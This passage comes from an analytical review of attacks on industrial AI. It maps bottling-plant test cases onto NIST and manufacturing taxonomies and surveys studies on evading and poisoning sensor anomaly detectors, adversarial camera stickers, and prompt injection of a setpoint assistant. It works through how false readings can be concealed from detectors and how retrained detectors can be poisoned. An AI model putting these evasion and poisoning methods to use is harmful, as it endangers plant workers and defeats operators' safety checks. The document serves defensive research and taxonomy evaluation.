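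Kiribuchi and colleagues also compared their classes with ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI, and listed five attacks that ATLAS lacked: attribute inference (working out a sensitive detail of a training record), property inference, prompt stealing (reconstructing a prompt from the content it produced), adversarial fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's safeguards) and Rowhammer. The comparison dates from 2025, so MITRE may have added some of them since. None of the five is needed to describe the test cases.

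The guide lists adversarial fine-tuning and code injection as missing from NIST's report. The claim about fine-tuning is too strong, because Vassilev and colleagues describe "fine-tuning circumvention", though their index has no entry for it. Code injection is a more useful addition for plants. Some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain programs that run when somebody loads the file. Unlike poisoning, which makes a camera model give wrong answers, injected code can take over the level 1 computer even if the model's answers are right. Formats such as ONNX and Safetensors avoid this by leaving out executable code.

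### The test cases on NIST's axes

| Case | Type | Stage | Goal | Capability | Likely knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Testing data control | Black-box |
| Maintenance | Predictive | Training | Integrity | Training data control, including labels | Gray-box |
| Detector | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Testing data control | Gray-box |
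| Assistant | Generative | Deployment | Integrity | Resource control | Black-box |

The last column is a judgement, because each attack could succeed with more or less knowledge. The contractor in the maintenance case has to know roughly how and when engineers retrain the model. In the detector case, the attacker has to know the alarm threshold or stay well below any likely one.

NIST's taxonomy directly fits all four cases because it lists each mechanism with at least one countermeasure. For evasion, it recommends adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. For poisoning, it lists access controls, training-data cleaning and records of the data's origin. For prompt injection, its recommendations include designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output. In the bottling plant, this would mean using a PLC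 that rejects dangerous pressures.

The match is weakest for the detector case. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are meant for inputs that an attacker has altered, but in this case every temperature reading is correct and the process itself has changed. The Japanese guide also directly matches all four cases, with similar countermeasures.

Neither document covers the ordinary security around the model. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that general measures, such as protection against unauthorised network access, are already in place. That assumption is wrong in plants where controllers still have default passwords, and there the attacker in the detector case may reach the PLC without any knowledge of AI.

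### What the axes leave out

All four cases count as integrity violations, although their physical consequences range from one burst bottle to an ammonia leak, because the goals refer to the model and not to the plant. In the maintenance case, the compressor model stays available, but the line stops when the compressor fails, so an integrity violation in the model leads to a loss of availability in the plant.

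Other schemes start from the harm an attack causes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recommends the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, which records an incident's impact and the sector it affected. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues for linking an attacker's influence to the operational objective it violates, because some failures don't fit neatly into the existing classes of attack. In the bottling plant, one such objective might be that no cracked bottle reaches the filler. A sticker and a jammed reject arm would both violate it. Safety engineers would find it natural to group the two together, but the grouping doesn't show whether to retrain the model or repair the arm, so they would also need to know the mechanism.

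**Timing** is missing too, apart from the division into training and deployment. A sticker has its effect within a single photograph, and false compressor records may do nothing for months. The detector attack depends on a sequence of inputs, which the usual formula for evasion doesn't capture. Suppose the detector simply predicts that each minute's temperature xₜ will equal the previous one. The attacker then has to satisfy

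|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ 0.5 °C for every minute t,

but nothing limits the total change |x_T − x₀| after T minutes. An attacker in a hurry could choose 0.45 °C a minute and reach the 6 °C drop in 14 minutes instead of an hour, still without an alarm from the detector.

*Baiting AI* (2026) describes an attacker that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to introduce minor disturbances that gradually shift what an industrial system treats as normal. If engineers retrain the anomaly detector on data from such a period, the drift that evaded the old model also poisons the new one. The same sensor readings then fall under both the deployment and training stages in NIST's taxonomy.

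The axes also don't record where the attacker is in the plant. The inspection and detector cases have the same type, stage, goal and capability in the table, because "testing data control" covers both a sticker on a bottle and control of the pasteuriser's PLC. Adding a Purdue level would separate them, because the sticker is in front of a level 0 camera and the attacker who controls the PLC is at level 1. The contractor with a historian account would be at level 3. The person who altered the manual on the supplier's website would have no level, because the Purdue model covers only the operator's own equipment and networks.

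## How manufacturing taxonomies divide attacks

Manufacturing researchers have long classified attacks by physical damage, timing and location, which NIST's axes leave out, though mostly without machine-learning models in mind. They record the attacker's method, the target or location in the plant, and the consequences. Some also record the attacker's goal and the change staff could observe in the product or process.

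The simplest scheme classifies attacks by the domain the attacker influences and the domain that is harmed. Each can be cyber or physical, so there are four classes. In *Manufacturing cybersecurity threat attributes and countermeasures*, Rahman, Wuest and Shafae (2023) give the example of an attacker who steals a password to reach a 3D printer's program (cyber-to-cyber) and then alters the program so that the part comes out the wrong shape (cyber-to-physical).

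This scheme is awkward to apply when an attack passes through a model. In the inspection case, the sticker is physical, the model's wrong answer is cyber, and the cracked bottle in the filler is physical again. An analyst who looks only at the two ends would classify the attack as physical-to-physical, the same class as hitting the filler with a hammer, and the record would omit the model.

### From stolen designs to quality control

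Rahman and colleagues merged ten earlier classifications into a "meta-taxonomy" of methods, locations, consequences and countermeasures. Seven of the ten cover only discrete manufacturing, which makes separate items such as gears. The other three also cover continuous-flow production. A taxonomy for the bottling plant needs to cover both, because bottles are separate items but the drink flows through the pasteuriser.

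The earlier schemes differ most in how they treat consequences. Pan and colleagues (2017) took confidentiality, integrity and availability from IT, so hiding a void in a part counts as an integrity attack. Wu and Moon (2017) added physical consequences such as severe injury and environmental disaster. Williams and colleagues started from five objectives based on NIST's advice to manufacturers: human safety, environmental safety, product quality, production goals and trade secrets. Their scheme can distinguish an ammonia leak from a stopped production line, which NIST's AI taxonomy can't. It also grades each effect as low, moderate or high, but Rahman and colleagues consider those grades subjective.

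A 2021 survey of digital manufacturing by Mahesh and colleagues divided targets by production phase. The design phase includes design software and the files that describe a part, and the manufacturing phase includes machines, sensors, actuators and controllers. The survey also linked these targets to six kinds of countermeasure, including anomaly detection and noise injection, which stops an eavesdropper from reconstructing a part from the sound of the printer. In Rahman and colleagues' summary, the anomaly detector appears as a defence but never as a target.

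Elhabashy and colleagues (2019) came closer to the bottling plant's problem by treating quality control as a target. For instance, an attacker can change the tolerances stored in the inspection system so that it accepts faulty parts or discards good ones. The glass supplier in the inspection case instead alters the bottle and leaves the inspection system alone.

The merger also exposed gaps. Tuptuk and Hailes (2018) had categorized potential attackers, and Wu and colleagues (2018) had categorized vulnerabilities in software, hardware, operating systems, networks and data. Rahman and colleagues still saw a need to classify attackers' motives, the physical deviations that attacks cause, and weaknesses in people, inspection and production processes. Two later taxonomies are attempts to fill these gaps.

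### The six layers of the 2024 taxonomy

*Taxonomy for Cybersecurity Threat Attributes and Countermeasures in Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Rahman, Cassandro and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in six layers, from the attacker to the defence. The table applies these layers to the maintenance case, in which a contractor writes false compressor records into the historian.

| Layer | Classes | The maintenance case |
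| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat actor | Cybercriminal, nation-state, ideologist, thrill seeker, competitor, partner, insider | Partner or insider |
| Method | 14 methods in three groups: cyber, cyber-physical, physical | False data injection |
| Target | Hardware; software; cloud storage and network; manufacturing environment; product; people | Software (algorithm) or cloud storage and network (information) |
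| Impact | Theft or monetary loss; system; operational; product | System (compressor) and operational (stopped line) |
| Observable anomaly | In data, process or product; five further types | Data, evolving |
| Countermeasure | Sorted by purpose, place of use and response | Access control |

The case fits under false data injection, but that class doesn't describe how the attack works. Rahman and colleagues define false data injection as malicious input that conceals errors and forces a system to execute particular commands. The contractor's records change what a model learns at the next retraining without forcing any command, and the taxonomy has no class for attacks that work this way.

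The fifth layer, which classifies anomalies, is the most useful addition. An instantaneous anomaly appears without warning, while an evolving one develops with the process. Communication anomalies include strange network traffic, and event-based anomalies are missing or unexpected events. In an integration anomaly, small deviations add up to a wrong final outcome although each component seems to work normally. In the detector case, the pasteuriser cools by 0.1 °C a minute, which is an evolving anomaly. An engineer who classifies it this way knows to check the trend over an hour as well as the change over a minute.

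Rahman and colleagues tried the taxonomy on two scenarios. In the first, based on reported sabotage by a Tesla employee in 2018, an insider gains extra access rights, creates false usernames and steals files from cloud storage. A login from an unfamiliar device is a communication anomaly, and the download is an event-based one, which suggests multi-factor authentication and intrusion detection as countermeasures.

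In the second scenario, an attacker alters the design of a 3D-printed gear to add voids near the base of a tooth, where stress is highest, so that the gear breaks in use. The anomaly is evolving if the printer briefly stops depositing material in every layer, and instantaneous if the attacker deletes a single command. Sensors that record the printer's sound or power consumption could detect either kind.

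The two scenarios show that the layers can be used to describe the steps of an attack in order, but they are weak tests of the taxonomy. Rahman and colleagues say they chose the examples to showcase its value, and neither example involves deceiving a model.

### Vulnerabilities as gaps in defences

In *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing*, Rahman and Shafae (2025) treat a vulnerability as a defence that is missing, badly designed or badly set up. Their five layers of defence are policies and procedures, cyber defences, personnel, inspection of finished products, and monitoring of the production process. An attacker who gets past the firewall may still have to avoid detection by a machinist, by a machine that measures the finished product, and by a power meter that monitors production.

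In their comparison, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 also recommends all five layers, though they think it gives only a basic overview of the defences. An operator that follows the framework therefore already has a place for each layer, but has to work out the details.

The example plant is a medium-sized company that makes parts from designs its customers upload. An attacker weakens an engine's connecting rod by adding a slot to its design or removing the rounding near a bolt hole. A measuring machine checks only the features that engineers programmed it to check, so it can miss the slot. It also compares the part with tolerances stored in the same cloud as the design, so the inspection is useless if the attacker has changed those too.

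The personnel layer has some experimental support. Rahman and Shafae cite two case studies in which people made parts from tampered files. The participants failed to identify the cause and were convinced that something had gone wrong in production. This fits the earlier suspicion that attacks on industrial models can pass for accidents, although these attacks were on files rather than models.

Another of their examples could come from the bottling plant. A sensor measures the fill level, and a robot pushes overfilled and underfilled bottles off the belt. If an attacker delays the robot by a few seconds, the bad bottle passes and the robot pushes off a good one instead. The sticker in the inspection case also lets a bad bottle pass, but it does so by causing a wrong judgement, not by delaying the robot. Counting rejects might help to tell the two attacks apart, because the delay leaves the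 number of rejects unchanged while the stickers reduce it.

Learned models appear mainly in the process layer. Rahman and Shafae warn that an anomaly detector may rely on too narrow a definition of normal behaviour, so attackers can stay within its limits. Attackers can also introduce changes gradually while the detector is learning, until it classifies them as normal. The first weakness is almost exactly the detector case, and the second is poisoning, though Rahman and Shafae don't use that word there. They also advise updating detectors regularly, which can make the second problem worse.

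### The 2026 survey and its examples

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on AI much more directly. It separates weaknesses (vulnerabilities) from the threats that exploit them and the resulting harms (side effects), which can create new vulnerabilities. For example, if nobody checks the training data (vulnerability), an attacker can poison it (threat) and worsen the model's performance (side effect).

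For ordinary machine learning, the survey lists data poisoning, model inversion, model extraction, adversarial attacks (roughly NIST's evasion) and cross-model attacks, in which an attacker manipulates one model to influence another. For language models, it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, prompt injection, inversion and payload splitting, which breaks a malicious instruction into harmless-looking pieces that the model reassembles.

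Another list covers attacks on AI that must act within strict deadlines, as in disaster response. It includes "time-based data poisoning", which means feeding in false data at a critical moment to influence an immediate decision. Under NIST's definitions this would be closer to evasion, because the model doesn't have to learn from the false data. An operator who took the name literally might inspect the training set and find nothing wrong.

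Most of the examples are illustrations. An attacker "might" feed faulty sensor data to a model that predicts product quality, or "could" trigger false maintenance alerts. These examples help explain a class of attack, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

Two other examples read like real incidents. In one, somebody plants manipulated entries in an aerospace company's maintenance logs, and a language model trained on them plays down turbine overheating. In the other, a contractor alters a model so that it overloads parts of a power grid whenever a certain region's name appears. Chigullapally and colleagues name neither company and give no date or source for either incident, so neither belongs in a count of attacks on industrial AI. They cite earlier research on poisoning in the first example, but that research supports only the possibility of such an attack.

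The survey's one measured result about attacks comes from a test of 36 real-world applications built on language models, of which 31 (86%) were open to prompt injection. The survey doesn't identify any of them as industrial, so this rate can't serve as an estimate for plants. It comes closest to industrial evidence in an account of language models writing PLC programs, where prompt injection could in some cases introduce unsafe commands, but it gives no frequency.

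The survey's better-documented industrial cases are about performance and accidents. It reports 99% accuracy for language models that detect compressor faults from live sensor data and historical reports. Models this accurate could still be seriously vulnerable to poisoning, because testers normally use records that nobody has tampered with. The survey also describes a near-accident in a European car plant, where poor lighting and reflections led a robot to misjudge the position of a worker's hands. No attacker was involved, but one might cause the same error deliberately with a reflective sticker.

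### Placing the four test cases

The table gives the closest class in each scheme and the grade of the match.

| Case | 2024 taxonomy | 2025 taxonomy | 2026 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Physical tampering with raw material: partial | Reliance on automated inspection: partial | Adversarial attack: partial |
| Maintenance | False data injection: partial | Weak anomaly detection: partial or direct | Data poisoning: direct |
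| Detector | Attack on a controller, evolving anomaly: partial | Weak anomaly detection: direct | Adversarial attack: partial |
| Assistant | Tampering with digital files: partial | Third-party partner: partial | Prompt injection: direct |

The 2024 taxonomy describes the glass supplier well because it has a class for partners who interfere with raw materials, which general AI taxonomies lack. But it doesn't record that the supplier's purpose was to fool a model.

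The 2025 taxonomy is a direct match for the detector case because it names the manipulation and recommends watching other physical signals, such as power consumption. A pasteuriser running 6 °C too cold would probably use less energy, so a power meter could reveal what the detector missed. The grade for the maintenance case is less certain because it depends on whether a model that predicts failures counts as an anomaly detector.

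The survey recommends validating and cleaning training data to counter data poisoning, and its advice for language models includes checking inputs and permissions. It gives no specific countermeasure for adversarial attacks, so the inspection case is only a partial match. The detector case fits the adversarial attack entry only loosely, because the temperature readings in that case are true.

In three of the four cases, the harm comes through a model while every controller works as programmed. (The exception is the detector case, where the attacker controls a PLC.) The nearest class in the 2024 taxonomy is the integration anomaly, because each component seems normal and the outcome is wrong. But that class requires small deviations to accumulate, and a single misclassification is enough to let a cracked bottle into the filler. The "algorithm" target doesn't quite fit either, since Rahman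 and colleagues pair it with compromised software and the inspection model's software is intact.

Rahman and Shafae's approach handles this problem better, because a gap in a defence can exist without any broken part. However, their scheme treats models mainly as defences. That suits the inspection model and the detector, but leaves no obvious place for an assistant that recommends setpoints. The survey lists "false predictions" as a side effect, which covers the assistant's bad advice but also errors that no attack caused, so analysts would have to record the prompt injection separately.

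### Would two analysts choose the same class?

Rahman and colleagues (2024) list eight requirements for a good taxonomy. It should build on accepted work, be easy to understand, use well-defined terms, have clearly defined classes and be useful. Its classes should also not overlap, they should cover every case, and different people should be able to repeat the classification. These last three requirements are the easiest to test.

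Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own taxonomy, one attacker can belong to several types and that impacts and anomalies are not mutually exclusive. The attack methods also overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Zero-day attack" refers to whether the weakness was publicly unknown, while "compromised software" refers to what the attacker did. The taxonomy classifies Stuxnet, the malware that altered controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment site, as a zero-day attack, but another analyst could reasonably classify it as compromised software.

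There is also no class for evasion or poisoning of a learned model. Adding classes would help, but each would need a clear boundary with the existing ones. The 2026 survey has more classes for AI, but not all of them have clear boundaries. It lists supply-chain problems as a vulnerability in its section on language models and as a threat in its section on urgent decisions.

Rahman and colleagues classified nine incidents and academic case studies themselves and report no test of whether independent analysts would classify them the same way. Their own classifications are somewhat inconsistent. Their scheme places digital files under cloud storage and networks, and they follow it in one case study, but in another they put design files under "manufacturing environment", a class meant for things like material properties and emissions. The contractor in the maintenance case is also hard to classify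 consistently, because the 2024 taxonomy classifies subcontractors as partners, separate from insiders, whereas Rahman and Shafae list third-party contractors under insider threats.

The more layers a scheme has, the less likely two analysts are to agree on a whole record. If they have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of six layers, and the layers are independent, they will agree on the whole record about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Testing agreement on each layer separately is therefore more realistic.

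Even then, raw agreement can be misleading if one class is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the analysts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two analysts each file 70 of 100 incidents under "network" and 30 under "hardware". By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An operator could run this test on its own incident reports before adopting a taxonomy, and the cases on which the analysts disagreed would show which definitions to sharpen.

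## Attacks on sensor and camera models under physical limits

The manufacturing taxonomies record where an attack happens and what it damages, but neither they nor general AI taxonomies record how much of the plant's data the attacker has to falsify. The usual formula for evasion in the general taxonomies lets an attacker change any part of the input by a small amount. An attacker who targets a plant's sensors faces three further limits. The attacker usually controls only some of the sensors, because they are in different places and report to different controllers. The false readings have to fit the true ones, since flows, pressures and temperatures depend on each other. Many attacks also take time to cause damage, so the deception has to last for minutes, hours or even months.

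### A false reading in a tank

A tank takes in 10 litres a minute and lets out 8, so its contents should grow by

ΔV = q_in − q_out = 10 − 8 = 2 litres a minute.

To make a tank overflow, an attacker can falsify the level sensor's reading so that it stays constant and the controller keeps the inlet open. The readings then contradict each other, because the flow meters show a net gain of 2 litres a minute while the level sensor shows none. After half an hour, the discrepancy is 60 litres. The attacker can remove it by also reporting an inflow of 8 litres a minute, equal to the outflow.

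That may create another contradiction. If a meter on the supply pipe still shows 10, it doesn't match the false inflow, and the attacker has to falsify that meter too. This continues until the attacker reaches a point that the plant doesn't measure.

An attacker's freedom depends on how many readings they can alter and how many relations the defender checks. The tank has three readings and one equation. An attacker who controls only the level can't change it without breaking the equation, but one who also controls the inflow can change both together so that the equation still holds. In general, if the attacker can alter m readings and the defender checks r independent linear relations, where m is larger than r, at least m − r independent combinations of changes pass the checks. A new meter that the attacker can't reach adds a relation without increasing m.

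Measurement errors give the attacker some leeway. If the plant tolerates a mismatch of 0.5 litres a minute, the attacker can report a rise of 1.5 instead of 2. Hiding 300 litres then takes ten hours. A check over a full hour would compare 120 litres with 90 and might find the gap, but staff could blame a badly calibrated meter.

### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Engineers can't write down every relation in a large plant, so a reconstruction-based anomaly detector learns them from normal data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The network reproduces familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly.

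The detector works in four steps. First, the network takes the recent readings of n sensors and predicts a value x̂ᵢ for each current reading xᵢ. Second, the detector computes the residual, here the average squared error:

ε = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Third, it compares ε with a threshold θ. In the version that Erba and colleagues attacked, θ is the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. With one reading a second, ε would exceed θ about 430 times a day in normal operation. In the fourth step, the detector therefore averages ε over a time window and raises an alarm only if this average exceeds θ.

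Suppose the network has learned only the tank's balance and returns the nearest set of readings that satisfies it. For the false readings (level change 0, inflow 10, outflow 8), it returns about (0.67, 9.33, 8.67). Each reading differs from the network's output by 0.67, so ε is 0.44, and the errors don't show which sensor is false. With θ = 0.2 and a window of three minutes, the average ε is 0.15 after the first false minute and 0.30 after the second, which sets off the alarm. If the attacker also reports an inflow of 8, the readings (0, 8, 8) satisfy the balance and ε is zero.

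The bottling plant's detector is much simpler because it compares each temperature only with the one a minute earlier. A reconstruction-based detector trained on normal pasteurisation would probably detect a temperature 6 °C too low. The attacker would then have to falsify the readings as well as cool the pasteuriser.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues tested this kind of concealment with an attacker who sits between the PLCs and the SCADA system and alters the data the detector receives. They used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and data from 82 sensors in WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore. Before any concealment, the detector's recall (the share of attack time steps it flags) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

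The table shows the detector's recall under three attack methods, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. A replay attacker sends old recordings of normal operation. A white-box attacker searches for readings that the detector classifies as normal. A black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and trains a separate network on intercepted normal data to make abnormal readings look normal.

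| Attacker | BATADAL, all sensors | WADI, all sensors | BATADAL, one PLC's sensors | WADI, one PLC's sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay needs no knowledge of the detector and works very well if the attacker controls every sensor. On WADI it achieves almost nothing when the attacker controls only one PLC, because the old readings no longer match the current readings from the rest of the plant. In one BATADAL test, replaying a chosen subset of sensors raised the detector's recall above its original level unless the subset included at least 40 of the 43. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails below about 95% of the sensors. Their results don't fully support this, since replaying one PLC's sensors in another BATADAL test reduced recall to 0.36.

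A white-box attacker needed to control only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors to reduce recall to 0.12. A black-box attacker with control of all the sensors and only 16 hours of normal data reduced it to 0.24.

Even at a recall of 0.12, the detector would on average flag 144 of the 1,200 time steps in a 20-minute attack with one reading a second, and a single alarm may be enough to alert a control-room operator. Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the process five times. The detector caught four of the manipulations without concealment and none with it. However, they assumed that the attacker controlled all the sensors, and they simulated the falsification of readings, so the live test doesn't show how well an attacker with access to one PLC could conceal a manipulation.

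In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues also limited how many values the attacker could alter, and still hid a range of real attacks from a detector. They considered the limit necessary because defeating a detector can be trivial for someone who controls most of its data.

Other early experiments had no physical constraints. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used data from a small power-grid testbed, with 128 features such as voltage angles and relay logs. The attacker knew the data but not the target model, and altered records of attacks so that a classifier would label them harmless. With the most damaging attack setting, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, missed 9,732 of 22,362 attack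 records (44%). With another, it missed 1,024 (5%). An attacker who can't see the classifier's output would have trouble choosing the better setting.

The reported size of the effect is also uncertain. Anthi and colleagues say that the random forest's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 16 points, but the scores they give (0.67 before and 0.57 after) differ by only 10 points. Their method doesn't require the altered voltages, currents and frequencies to be possible together on a real grid, so the 44% may overstate what an attacker could achieve there.

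*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) presents a more recent attack that requires less of the attacker. It targets detectors that monitor network traffic in fixed time windows. The attacker changes only the timing of their own packets, so that some fall into a neighbouring window. For example, if a detector raised an alarm at 100 packets per window, a burst of 120 could pass as 90 followed by 30. The attacker never queries the detector, and because they alter no process values, they have no physical relations to satisfy.

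Ennaji and colleagues found that the attack reduced detection of traffic flows with enough packets but left detection of other kinds of attack traffic almost unchanged. A comparison method that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often, but an operator could notice the queries.

### Poisoning a detector before the attack

An attacker who can't hide an attack while it happens may be able to poison the detector's training data beforehand. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tests a kind of attack that NIST's taxonomy describes, the poisoning of regularly retrained detectors. In its threat model, the operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, and the attacker controls one water-level sensor and knows everything about the detector. The attacker gradually moves the sensor's readings towards the values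 needed for the final attack, and both the PLC and the detector receive the false values.

Researchers simulated seven attacks from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the simpler of two poisoning methods succeeded in all seven and needed 1 to 11 false sequences. With 30 time steps, the same method succeeded in six and needed 5 to 39. A longer input helps the defender because each false value has to fit more of the readings before and after it.

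The threshold also affected how difficult poisoning was. Two of the seven attacks changed the reported water level by only a millimetre a second, and at the default threshold they needed just one or two false sequences. Halving the threshold made poisoning harder and stopped it in many configurations. Kravchik and colleagues lowered the threshold to a quarter of its default on SWaT without causing false alarms, though a plant with noisier sensors might have less room to lower it.

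The detector was retrained after every false sequence. In a plant that retrains monthly, 39 sequences would take more than three years, and genuine changes in the process could undo the attacker's work in the meantime. The contractor in the maintenance case has an easier task, because the engineers there retrain on whatever the historian contains and no alarm filters out suspicious records.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied this more direct route in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 types of detector on stored SWaT data, adding attack records as if they were normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. At one record a second, 1% is about 46 minutes of operation.

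The best detector on clean data, a neural network that reconstructs sequences, had an F1 score of 0.88. With 1% of randomly chosen attack records in its training data, the score fell to 0.44. A detector that measures the distance to similar training records fell from 0.85 to 0.34. One based on principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the data in a few main directions, started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.05 in any test. This makes sense because a single mislabelled record can make similar attacks look normal to a distance-based detector, but hardly changes a summary of the whole dataset.

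Operators should therefore consider both a detector's accuracy on clean data and its stability when the training data is contaminated. The isolation forest method lost no performance under contamination, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

Detectors could do better or worse in practice. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records randomly, so of two readings taken a second apart, one could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The false records may therefore have closely resembled the attacks in the test, which would exaggerate the damage to distance-based detectors. But they also set each detector's threshold with clean, labelled data that a plant may not have, and their attacker didn't optimise the false records. PCA's good result therefore doesn't guarantee that it would withstand a skilled attacker, and Ozbek and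 colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

These experiments also assume that all the training data is in one place. In **federated learning**, several plants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a coordinator, who averages them. If ten plants share a compressor model this way and nine report a warning threshold of 4.0 mm/s, an attacker must report 8.0 from the tenth to raise the average to 4.4, which the coordinator would easily spot. With three compromised plants, about 5.3 from each is enough, and this could pass for a real difference between compressors. The coordinator can't inspect the vibration records behind an update, and a poisoned average affects all ten plants. Results from central training therefore don't show whether federated learning is safer.

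### False health reports in predictive maintenance

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the maintenance case. It uses 2,205 operating cycles of a hydraulic test rig, recorded on 17 sensor channels. Models estimate the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and pressure accumulator, and a separate anomaly detector checks whether the channels agree. The attacker rescales or shifts the readings of chosen channels to make a worn part look healthier without raising an alarm.

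Their measure of vulnerability is the least evidence the attacker has to show the detector per unit of harm:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, over all changes b for which u·b = 1.

Here b represents the attacker's changes to the readings, J describes how the detector's residual responds to them, and u describes how the condition estimate responds. The full version also weights the residuals by their normal noise. If Γ is zero, the detector has a blind spot. The tank has one when the attacker controls both the level and the inflow, because the false level then causes harm without changing the residual.

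Γ depends on the decision as well as the sensors. For one pair of temperature and vibration channels, Γ was more than 400 times lower for the accumulator than for the cooler with the same detector. A supplier's claim that a detector "protects" certain sensors is therefore incomplete unless the supplier also specifies which predictions depend on them.

Ordinary tests can miss such blind spots. One detector, which checked eight independent combinations of features, flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But when Chebolu and colleagues examined cases that combined one to four channels with a maintenance task, the same detector had a blind spot in 64.7% of them, at least for very small changes. With four or fewer independent feature combinations, at least 98.9% of the cases had a blind spot. An attacker can adjust two quantities per channel, so three or four channels provide six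 or eight. The tank's rule that m must not exceed r applies here too.

A blind spot for tiny changes doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so Chebolu and colleagues also searched for larger changes. In 94 of 680 test cases (14%), they turned a correct result into a falsely reassuring one without triggering an alarm. Ranking the cases by Γ put a median of four of these failures in the first ten checks, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking by how strongly the condition estimate reacts to the channels also put four there.

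The main tests assumed a white-box attacker. Attackers who had to build their own copies of the models still achieved between about a third and all of the white-box effect, so keeping the models secret gives limited protection.

In this experiment, the attacker falsifies readings while the models are in use, rather than before retraining as in the maintenance case. The hydraulic experiment shows that false readings can make a worn machine look healthy, and the SWaT experiment shows that contaminated archives can damage a detector, but neither experiment tests both effects together.

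### Stickers in front of a camera

Attacks on cameras face different limits. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial patches, notes that a patch attacker manipulates objects in the scene and needs no access to the digital images. This contradicts ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on an industrial security blog, which assumes that an attacker has to touch the plant's data pipeline or production line. In the inspection case, for example, the glass supplier touches only a bottle, before it reaches the plant.

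The sticker still has to work under real lighting and from the camera's actual position. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes a test of a printed patch, photographed with a phone in 540 frames. The attacked model's average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres, so the patch worked best at close range. Brighter light also weakened it. An inspection camera typically views a well-lit bottle from close up, so the short distance helps the attacker but the lighting weakens the patch.

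That test used a general object detector, and a model trained to detect cracks in glass may respond differently. ISAGCA reports field tests in which environmental conditions cut the success of patches by up to 64%, but the figure is second-hand and may not apply to a bottling line. Running printed patterns through the line during acceptance testing, with different lighting, angles and conveyor speeds, as the post suggests, would give an operator more relevant evidence.

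How reliable the sticker has to be depends on the attacker's aim. If a supplier uses it to pass off a batch of 1,000 cracked bottles and it works half the time, the line still rejects about 500, and the plant will probably complain. A saboteur who wants one bottle to burst in the filler can succeed with a much less reliable sticker.

Some defences can remove patches from an image before the model processes it. Two largely eliminated the printed patch in the 2025 test, but a third often misclassified people as patches. On a bottling line, misclassifying a label or reflection in the same way could cause the line to reject sound bottles. *SpaNN* reports at least 96.64% accuracy in detecting patch attacks on image classifiers. Even so, if the remaining 3.36% were false alarms on clean images, a line inspecting 10,000 bottles an hour would have 336 false alarms an hour.

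A second physical measurement avoids some of these problems. ISAGCA recommends comparing the camera's result with other readings, such as pressure. The bottling plant could pump air into each empty bottle and check for leaks, which would reveal many cracks whatever the sticker looks like. The leak test serves the same purpose as an extra flow meter on the tank.

### What testbeds and public datasets leave untested

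Most of these results come from a few water systems. The studies by Kravchik and colleagues and by Ozbek and colleagues both use SWaT, so their agreement that poisoning works is weaker evidence than matching results from two independent plants would be. The physical relations in a pasteuriser or an ammonia compressor are different and may constrain an attacker more or less than those in a water system.

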